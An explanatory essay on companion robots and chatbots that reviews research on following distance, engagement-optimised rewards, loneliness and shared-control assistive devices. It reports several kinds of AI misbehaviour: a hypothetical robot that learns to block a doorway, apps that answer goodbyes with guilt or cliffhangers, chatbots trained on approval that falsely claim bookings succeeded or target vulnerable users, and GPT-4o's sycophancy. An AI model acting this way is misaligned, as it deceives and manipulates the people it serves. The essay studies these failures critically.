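It is hard to predict how close a person will want a robot to be. Neggers and colleagues mention earlier research in which about 40 per cent of people were comfortable with a robot less than 45 centimetres away, and another study in which older people stopped a small humanoid at 160 to 180 centimetres. In their own experiments, though, older participants were slightly more comfortable than younger ones. The right distance also depends on what the robot is about to do. *Look Further* (2026), which concerns robots in the corridors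 of residential buildings, reports a ten-person pilot study in which participants liked the robot to move aside for them. They found it uncomfortably close if it waited until it was 6 metres away, and some found it confusing if it moved at 10 metres, so the team chose 8.

### Company that follows people home

The distances above come from encounters lasting minutes. In *Sharing spaces, sharing lives*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues studied eight adults aged 21 to 32 over nine sessions in about six weeks. The participants acted as if they lived in a house near the University of Hertfordshire, where an artificial assistant reminded them of activities and told them when the doorbell rang or the toast was ready. The assistant appeared in two robots with the same head, lights and sounds, but only one could move around the house.

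Participants said they felt closer to the mobile robot than to the stationary one when asked to compare them directly, and they rated it more likeable (4.38 out of 5, against 3.93). On a separate scale of closeness, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Many said that a robot that followed them around made them feel they were sharing the experience, although they conceded that this had no practical benefit. Movement was not the only difference between the robots, since the mobile one could also carry things and the stationary one could make video calls.

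Following can therefore be enjoyable in itself, and a designer who rewards it is not necessarily pursuing a meaningless metric. But these visitors were young and went home afterwards. Longer trials with older people are feasible. *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment* (Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, 2019) reports a 20-week field study with 20 seniors.

Some ratings of robot companionship measure technical performance. *Gimbal-Based Human Tracking for Companion Robots Using Continual Learning* (2026) reports that ten users aged 22 to 28 gave a following robot an average of 4.6 for "companionship". The paper uses that term for how well the robot keeps track of a user who keeps changing position beside it, so a robot could get full marks while following someone who wanted it to stop.

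In a care home, closeness also includes whether a robot comes through a resident's front door. Some residents in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) were happy for a robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. One did not want to interact with it every day. Changing how closely the robot follows her would not help on days when she wants it to stay outside.

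### The robot in the doorway

A reward for closeness can restrict where someone goes. In an invented example, a robot earns one point for each minute it spends within one metre of a woman in a two-room flat. Her armchair is 90 centimetres from the only doorway, which leads to the kitchen, and the robot is wide enough to block it. She likes to go to the kitchen and back once an hour, and each time she changes rooms, the robot is out of range for two minutes and earns nothing. It would therefore earn more by standing in the doorway while she sits in her armchair, which would keep her out of the kitchen.

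If the robot waits on the far side of the chair, it misses four minutes and earns 56 points an hour. If it waits in the doorway, she cannot get past, so she sits down again and it earns 60. It also earns points while she stands in front of it and asks it to move. Early in training, the robot stops in different places more or less at random. Waiting in the doorway earns slightly more points, so training makes it stop there more often, until it hardly waits anywhere else. This happens even though the program contains no plan to keep her in.

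Suppose the designer now adds a minimum distance of half a metre. This is an improvement, because the robot no longer presses against her legs. But the doorway is 90 centimetres from the chair, so waiting there still earns 60 points. If the rule makes the robot back away when she walks up to it, she can get to the kitchen, but only as fast as the robot reverses. If the rule only forbids the robot to approach her, it can stay in the doorway, since she was the one who moved.

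Rewarding a longer distance could make the problem worse. If the robot earns points only when it is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres from her, and her chair is against the far wall of a small room, the doorway may be one of the few places where it can earn them.

Banning the robot from stopping in doorways would solve this problem, but it could still block her way elsewhere, such as in front of the fridge. The designer could instead take away 10 points for each trip the robot prevents, which would reduce the doorway's total to 50. The robot would then have to recognise when she wants to go, which is hard because someone who has given up asking looks much like someone who is happy to sit. A more general solution is to reward the robot for keeping her options open, which researchers can measure in bits.

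She also needs to be able to send the robot away. If it keeps earning a point a minute while it is away at her request, it loses nothing by obeying. If it earned more than that, it would gain by annoying her until she sent it away.

None of the robots in these studies learned to block a door, and engineers are aware of the risk. All eight planning programs that Ye and colleagues tested adjust the robot's position using a method meant to keep it out of the person's way. However, the simulated doorways were 2.5 to 3.4 metres wide, far wider than those in most homes. A robot could also delay someone considerably and still pass the test, because each run lasts twice as long as the person would need without the robot, and the robot succeeds if it avoids collisions and has not lost the person at the end. Any waiting within 1.2 metres of the robot would count towards its comfort score.

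## Companion apps and toys tuned to keep people talking

A chatbot's replies can make a conversation harder to leave. In 2023 the engineers of the companion app Chai published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, an unusually open account of how they trained it to keep people talking. The models they used are tiny by today's standards and the method is now mostly of historical interest, but it is still the clearest example of how a goal as harmless as lively conversation can lead engineers to penalize a chatbot when conversations end.

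### How Chai scored a reply

The engineers automatically labelled every reply in records of past conversations. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and as a failure if not. With K = 1, only the last reply of each conversation counted as a failure. With K = 2, the last two did, and this setting led to longer conversations in their tests.

They used these labels to train a reward model, a program that takes the recent conversation and a possible reply and estimates how likely the reply is to be engaging. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest estimate. The chatbot did not change, so users only received replies it might have given anyway. Drafting 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14 per cent longer but took four times as much computing.

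The labels don't reflect why a conversation ended. Suppose one user wants help wording an apology, gets it in three replies and leaves happy. Another chats for 20 replies, then gets bored and leaves. With K = 2, the happy user's conversation yields one success and two failures, while the bored user's yields 18 successes and two failures. The reply that got the apology right is labeled a failure. More data will not correct this error, because a reply that finishes a task is always more likely than others to come last.

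The same thing happens when a user wants to stop. Suppose she writes that she ought to get some sleep. If the reward model estimates a 20 per cent chance that "Good night!" will lead to more conversation, and a 70 per cent chance that a hint about a secret will, the app sends the hint. The percentages are invented, but the selection rule is Chai's, and it would produce cliffhangers even if no engineer asked for them.

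The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70 per cent longer and a rise in retention of more than 30 per cent. The largest increase in length among the detailed results is 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The rise in retention came from a month-long test in which conversations grew by only 17 per cent. Scoring for continued conversation lengthened conversations most, by 24 per cent, but did least for retention. Scoring for replies that users accepted lengthened them by only 4 per cent, so users did not come back simply because their conversations had been longer.

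### What Meta has disclosed since

The fullest recent account comes from Meta, which lets people create and chat with artificial characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters and states that the goal is to increase engagement. It measures both the breadth of engagement, meaning how regularly people use the characters, and its depth, meaning how much people use them over a week, counting only those who use them at all.

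Meta's main reward comes from trained annotators, who compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. A reward model learns to predict their choices. Nie and colleagues found users' own behaviour too noisy for this purpose, but they used two signals from it to help select training examples: a thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. The ten-minute signal is close to Chai's label with K = 1 and has the same flaw, although it has less influence on the result here.

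Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. One gain came from letting the model send unrequested pictures.

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's about 71 per cent of the time, yet depth fell by 2.9 per cent when people used it. The model had learned to earn high scores from the reward model in ways that did not please users, and had begun to scatter emojis. The team now treats a preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign. This sensible check guards against a faulty reward model, but it would not stop a new version that raised engagement for a bad reason.

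### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A message sent after a goodbye counts towards engagement figures like any other. De Freitas and colleagues first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 12 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

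The team then audited six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai. Across these five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, which is the 37 per cent that the study reports. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the overall share to 31 per cent.

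About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might at the end of an evening. This was the most common type and among the mildest. Others are hard to excuse, such as the 13 per cent in which the character acted out holding the user back or refused to let them leave.

The audit gives little support for blaming reward models like Chai's. Chai, the company that had published a method for prolonging conversations, had the lowest share of the five. But its app may have changed since 2023, and the others may use similar methods without saying so. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else.

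### Why people stay after saying goodbye

To test whether such replies work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

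| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 1.59 | 74 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |

The increase of up to 14 times comes from the last row. It is so large because people who received a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the hint added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds. That is a small effect on one evening, though it could add up for someone who uses a companion every day. The participants also said goodbye because the program told them to, and people who have their own reason to leave might be harder to keep talking.

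The hint worked by making people curious. In a sample of conversations that the researchers read, everyone who replied to the hint wanted to know what the one more thing was. The pushier replies made people angry, and they also wrote back, to complain or to correct the chatbot, but their anger did not keep them there longer. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint were much more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy the conversation more. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

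Many people also replied out of politeness. In the sample, 75 per cent of those who wrote again repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent did so politely. After the character acted out grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". A company that counted these messages as engagement would be counting attempts to leave.

In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advises companies that make money from engagement to reconsider these tactics, or at least to use only some of them. His own results suggest that this advice will not end the use of the most effective one, the hint. It kept people talking longest without making them any more likely to want to quit the app, so a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to keep it.

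In an interview reported by Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. But people who read the exchanges did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. In a 2026 talk, De Freitas reported that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intention to manipulate them.

### Toys that call for attention

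Some toys required children's attention long before any toy could hold a conversation. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet from 1996 that died unless its owner fed and looked after it by pressing buttons. Children and adults grew attached to it even though they knew it was not alive. Michal Luria, a researcher Karpas interviewed, thinks that chatbot users likewise respond socially to chatbots, even though very few mistake them for people.

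A toy with a chatbot inside can ask aloud for attention just when a child wants to stop playing. In its 2025 toy-safety review, *Trouble in Toyland*, the US consumer group PIRG reported that some of the AI toys it tested gave dismayed responses when the tester said it was time to go. These tests show that some toys on sale respond this way, but not how often they do so at home or whether children play longer as a result. The experiments on farewells don't answer these questions because all the participants were adults. Many of them felt obliged to be polite to a character they had met 15 minutes earlier. A child who has slept beside a toy for months may find it even harder to walk away, but nobody has tested this in a comparable experiment.

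### When approval is the reward

Companies can also train a chatbot on users' approval. This seems to avoid the problem with endings, since a satisfied user can approve of a reply and leave. Han, Chen and colleagues tried this with Meta's general assistant in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, and combined its score with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave the heart score the most weight received 28 per cent more hearts than the version that ignored it.

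Users give a heart to only about one message in 1,000, often as a friendly way to end a conversation. Optimising too hard for hearts taught Meta's model to add goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Neither Meta's hearts, which made endings look good, nor Chai's label, which makes them look bad, records whether the user wanted to stop.

As the weight on hearts increased, the scores for helpfulness and safety fell, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. The model's tone also became more "positive and bubbly".

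Training a chatbot on user approval can have worse effects than a cheerful tone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on approval from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to provide it.

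Most real users would presumably object to that, so the researchers made only 2 per cent of the simulated users approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the rest sound advice. Suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and the other two only to harmful encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that can tell the users apart and gives each group what it approves of gets all 100. Training for approval therefore rewards the chatbot for finding the two users it can harm, and a company that saw 100 per cent approval would have no reason to look for them.

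The obvious remedies worked only in part. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but hardly changed how it treated vulnerable users. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then steered more users away from booking, which is harder to spot than a lie.

These experiments were simulations, and the researchers wrote the users' preferences themselves. They acknowledge that some of these preferences were unrealistic, especially in a setting where users who followed harmful advice then had a good time and gave higher ratings. We therefore cannot infer from the experiments how often real training produces manipulation, but they show that a model can learn it through ordinary training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without anyone intending it.

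### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar but much milder problem reached the public in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

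The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and has not published separate tests of each change, so we do not know how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

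Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns and released the model. However, the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test, so a good test result does not independently confirm that the training went well. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems of this kind even when the A/B results are favourable.

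Sycophancy persisted after that version, and it occurs in other companies' chatbots too. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, studied conversations where people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. On these subjects, a chatbot usually gets only one side of the story and cannot check it.

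### Who steers the conversation?

A companion can also steer a conversation through what it asks about next, which is harder to spot in a transcript than flattery or farewell hooks. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and gave it a goal for each conversation that they did not reveal at first. Twenty-two adults chatted with Day over a month, for about 75 hours in total. The researchers then interviewed the participants and gradually showed them Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of them.

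Participants felt that neither they nor Day was simply in charge. They set limits, gave minimal answers or tested Day with nonsense, and Day persisted, gave way or changed the subject. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking about the same topic, and felt that it was taking over when it announced that it was bored and wanted to talk about something else. A designer can't avoid this problem just by telling a companion to be more curious or more spontaneous, because either style can make people feel they are losing control.

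Learning about the hidden goals gave some participants more confidence. Others were disenchanted, as if they had seen the strings on a puppet. Yun and colleagues therefore suggest that a companion should explain its goals when the user asks, rather than interrupting every conversation to explain them. This would suit people who enjoy the illusion, but it relies on users suspecting that there is something to ask about. Day's users could also leave whenever they liked, a form of control that a manipulative reply to a goodbye is meant to weaken.

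### The case for an engaging companion

Chai's engineers would object to much of this, saying that people open a companion app for entertainment and get nothing from it if they find it dull. On this view, a long conversation is no more suspicious than a long novel. De Freitas has also found that companions can make people feel less lonely, and he thinks developers could in principle provide the benefits without the manipulation.

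The best evidence for the engineers' view is retention. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse can keep a person in a session, but starting a new one is a considered decision, though real users may also open an app out of habit. Still, when Chai scored replies by whether users accepted them, people came back more often although their conversations were hardly any longer. The change seems more likely to have given users something they valued than to have exploited their impulses.

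Some of Meta's changes probably served users as well. In tests, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent to 5.8 per cent over seven versions, so people were more likely to get the character they had asked for. Needless refusals in users' own conversations fell from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. Fixing a frustrating product can increase engagement and also serve users better.

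When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, many users complained that the new model was much less friendly and encouraging, and the company brought the old one back, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. These complaints deserve more weight than a thumbs-up rating because the users had tried both models and took the trouble to object. But they came from people who already liked the old model, some of whom may have liked it for its flattery.

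A developer who accepts the case for engaging companions could still stop rewarding them for keeping people from leaving. Excluding any reply that comes just before or after a goodbye would partly fix Chai's label, because a friendly ending would no longer count as a failure. This would be easy, but most people leave without saying goodbye. If farewells appear in only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, at least three-quarters of endings would still count against the last reply, even when the person had got what they came for.

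## What regular use of companions does to people

Some heavy users of companions are lonely. Companions may have made them lonelier, but lonely people also have more reason than others to try one. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. People who used companions more did have smaller social networks, but they may have drifted away from friends or had few to begin with.

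Expert assessments are also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on both benefits and harms, including a paper which found that companions reduce loneliness and another on harm from emotional dependence on the companion app Replika. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the risks underexplored and likely to vary with the user, the purpose and the design of the software.

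### A year with Character.AI

Following the same people over time is one way to find out what comes first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more intensively and more for companionship a year later. At the follow-up, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

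The link is weak. The researchers measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. A user one standard deviation above the average for intensity had about 0.17 less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being, but their own figures make "mainly" doubtful. After they controlled for contact, intensity of use still had an association of −0.06 with well-being, about three times as large as the indirect association through contact. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but this does not show that it is zero.

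The study cannot show cause either. It measured in-person contact, the proposed link between use and well-being, only in the second survey, at the same time as use and well-being themselves. Someone who lost touch with friends in the spring and turned to Character.AI in the summer would have given the same answers as someone who started using Character.AI in the spring and lost touch with friends in the summer. Almost two-thirds of the original group also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. The analysis corrects only for known differences between those who stayed and those who left.

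The study is more informative about how use changes. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people who start using a chatbot for entertainment or help may therefore come to see it as a companion.

### What chance decided and what people chose

A randomised trial avoids self-selection by assigning participants to conditions at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged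 from 1 minute to almost 28.

| Difference between participants | Who or what decided it | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Chance | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Chance | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Chance | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day | The participant | +0.03 | +0.10 |

The figures are small regression coefficients, adjusted for people's starting scores. Those for voice and topic are evidence of cause, but those for time spent talking are only correlations, as is the finding that people who talked for longer socialised less. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT for longer.

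Even the comparison between voice and text is imperfect, because the figures in the table hold daily time constant. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, and if that extra time does any harm, the voice figures leave it out. The advantages of voice also shrank among people who talked for longer.

Across the whole trial, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But everyone was using a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare them with, and a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes.

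The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a better test of whether a companion's warmth affects health. After four weeks, people whose chatbot sought a relationship had the same emotional health as those whose chatbot avoided one. The margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large effect is unlikely. But the relationship-seeking chatbots made people sadder at parting and raised their wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

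A moderately relationship-seeking version produced the most attachment, not the most intense one. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that moderate level. Developers can't rely on users being put off by too much warmth, because users may become attached well before that point.

People in this trial were also randomly assigned to discuss either their feelings or British politics. Those who discussed feelings had slightly worse emotional health at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations, which fits the small increase in loneliness that Fang and colleagues found with personal topics. But talking about feelings may not have done any harm. Compared with 1,506 people who had chatted only once, those who discussed politics were better off after a month, and those who discussed feelings were about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that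 people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations. This comparison is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned to chat once or for a month.

### Replika against word games

Neither trial compared chatbot users with people who didn't use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did, randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

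Replika was also not especially hard to give up. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62 per cent of the word-game players had kept playing after the trial, while only 22 per cent of the Replika users had kept chatting. This is good evidence against the idea that companions hook almost anyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, since these participants had signed up for a paid study. The word game also offered a new puzzle every morning, which is a strong reason to come back.

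Replika users reported a greater need for company after one and two weeks (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5), but the difference had disappeared by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this need as a desire to connect with other people. However, the questions asked whether participants wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and a person who felt lonely that evening might well say yes.

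Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but they did not score better on social health. Users may therefore overstate how much a companion has helped them.

The trial could easily have missed a small effect. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, but will usually miss one of 0.1. Slow changes are even harder to detect. If, hypothetically, a companion made people lonelier by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the difference would be only 0.03 after three weeks but about 0.5 after a year, which would matter a great deal. About half of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study had used the app for more than a year before taking part.

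### Relief from loneliness

Some experiments have found that companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. During a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after their conversations, apparently because they felt heard, but the relief did not build up from day to day.

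De Freitas also reports a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. The control group was given no alternative, so another pleasant daily activity might have helped as much. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than a companion did. The human pairs had an advantage, since they had met briefly in person before they started texting.

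These results are compatible with Guingrich and Graziano's, because someone can feel better after every conversation and still be as lonely after three weeks as at the start. Even temporary relief is worth having for a person with nobody to talk to on a bad evening.

### Two weeks without AI

The clearest evidence that chatbots can reduce contact with other people comes from a randomized trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This effect is small. A random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53 times in 100. The two-week group also had more contact with people in person, but its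 mood and general well-being did not improve significantly.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84 per cent used it mainly for productivity, and only 3 per cent of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they could not use it, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact by always being ready to help, even if it does nothing to encourage affection or prolong conversations.

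The benefit was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent on it each day. So daily time may be a poor measure of how far an assistant has replaced other people. Someone who habitually asks it every small question might spend only a few minutes a day on it.

The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations. But participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give up AI for two weeks may deliberately see more of their friends. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14 per cent of the two-week group, so the people who remained may have differed in other ways. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI in return for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most dependent users. We also can't assume that an isolated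 person who lost an AI companion would find someone else to talk to.

### Robots in older people's homes

Companion robots are often given to isolated people, but the evidence about their effects is limited. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of social robots in people's homes, nearly all with older people. Most of the studies had fewer than 20 participants, few lasted more than three months, and only five were randomised trials. The review covers what makes people use or abandon a robot, so it gives no overall estimate of the effect on loneliness.

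Some individual accounts are encouraging. In one study of Hyodol, a doll-like robot that stayed in some homes for years, all the participants said they felt less lonely or bored because the robot got them talking. Eight of them appeared to have no contact with their families. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how they would have felt with a regular visitor or without a robot.

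The review also shows how self-selection affects robot studies. In eight studies, people with fewer social ties or less independence were more willing to use the robot. In 11, participants saw robots as useful for others, such as people older or lonelier than themselves. If mostly isolated people keep their robots, long-term users will be lonelier than average even if the robots help them.

In studies lasting three months or less, people often lost interest once they knew what a robot could do. But longer use could also make people more confident with the robot and fonder of it. A trial lasting a few weeks may therefore record the loss of interest but end before people grow attached.

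### When the robot leaves

A withdrawal test measures how people fare after they lose a system's help. Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, ran a small test with 13 people aged 71 to 89 in Japan, nearly all of them living alone at home. Each had a small humanoid robot called RoBoHoN for one to four months. The robot started interactions without waiting for its owner to speak. It said good morning and good night, and sang, danced or exercised at random to attract attention.

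The participants' average rating for "I feel lonely" rose sharply, from 1.77 out of 5 when the researchers took the robots away to 2.77 two months later. The study has no rating from before the robots arrived, so the participants may have ended up lonelier than they were originally, or they may have returned to the loneliness that the robots had relieved. The study also had no comparison group to show whether something else had changed over those two months. Relatives and care staff noticed little difference, rating the participants' loneliness at 2.53 and then 2.80.

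In interviews, nine participants said they had got over the loss of the robot within a week, often because housework, health problems or social activities distracted them. Three took a month or more, and one said she had not felt lonely at all. None regretted having had the robot. One woman said it had made her more open with other people, and that she had stayed more open after it was gone.

The hardest case was a woman in a nursing home who had often screamed before the robot came. Her caregiver said that she screamed more often after it left, especially at night, and only then realised how much it had calmed her. But the caregiver said the robot had also seemed to encourage her to be aggressive towards certain residents. Bringing it back might have comforted her but also made her aggressive towards them again, and the caregiver feared that losing it a second time would make her worse.

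The robot's habit of speaking first did not suit everyone. According to her daughter, one participant set its alarm by accident, then worried about when it would start talking in the morning, and may have been relieved when it was gone. The pilot did not compare this robot with one that waited for people to speak, so it cannot show whether speaking first made people more attached.

Companies can also take a companion away by changing its software. De Freitas reports that Replika users' posts became sadder after the company removed erotic role-play from the app. In a survey, users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet.

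Three other people in the Japanese trial bought a robot of the same type when the researchers came to collect theirs, so they never had to go without one. Yamazaki and colleagues left them out of the analysis. They may well have been among the most attached participants, and if so, the results understate how hard it is to lose a robot.

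## Robot arms and wheelchairs that share control with the user

A machine that is moving your spoon or wheelchair is much harder to ignore than an annoying companion robot. People with spinal cord injuries and other severe motor impairments use robot arms and powered wheelchairs to do things they would otherwise need a carer for, but these devices can be hard to steer. A robot hand can move in three directions and turn in three ways, while a joystick controls only two or three of these movements at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes.

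Shared control, which robotics researchers usually call shared autonomy, makes a robot arm or wheelchair easier to operate by letting the device handle some of the control. The device and the user may divide the work. For example, a wheelchair may steer while its driver sets the speed. The device may also continuously blend its own commands with the user's.

### How a device blends two commands

The usual formula is

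output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control of the movement, and at 1 the robot does. Suppose the user steers right and the robot steers forward with equal force. At α = 0.25 the output is three parts right to one part forward, so the arm moves about 18 degrees away from the user's direction. At α = 0.75 the proportions are reversed and it moves about 72 degrees away.

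The table shows how far the arm's movement departs from the user's direction in this case and in one where the user and the robot nearly agree.

| α | Robot steers 90° away from the user's direction | Robot steers 10° away from the user's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 18° | 2.5° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 5° |
| 0.75 | 72° | 7.5° |
| 1 | 90° | 10° |

The same α can therefore feel very different to the user. At 0.75, she will hardly notice the help if the robot is heading for the cup she wants, but will have to steer against it if it is heading for another one. The plain formula also slows the arm when the commands conflict. With α at 0.5, the arm moves at 71 per cent of its normal speed if the commands are at right angles and stops if they are directly opposed.

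The angles in the table are disagreement angles, which a computer can calculate during a movement:

disagreement angle = arctan2(|output × user command|, output · user command)

The first quantity in the brackets, the length of the cross product, measures how far the two directions diverge sideways, and the second, the dot product, measures how far they point the same way. The function arctan2 turns the pair into an angle between 0 and 180 degrees. In the example with α at 0.25, the two quantities are 0.25 and 0.75, so the angle is 18 degrees.

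Many devices set α automatically, based on how reliably they can estimate what the user is reaching for. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes an arm that calculates a confidence score for each object. The score is higher if the user's commands agree with the robot's route to the object, and if the hand is already close to it. The arm gives no help when confidence is below a lower threshold. Above that threshold, α rises linearly with confidence until it reaches a maximum at an upper threshold. If the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8 and the maximum is 0.6, a confidence of 0.5 gives an α of 0.3.

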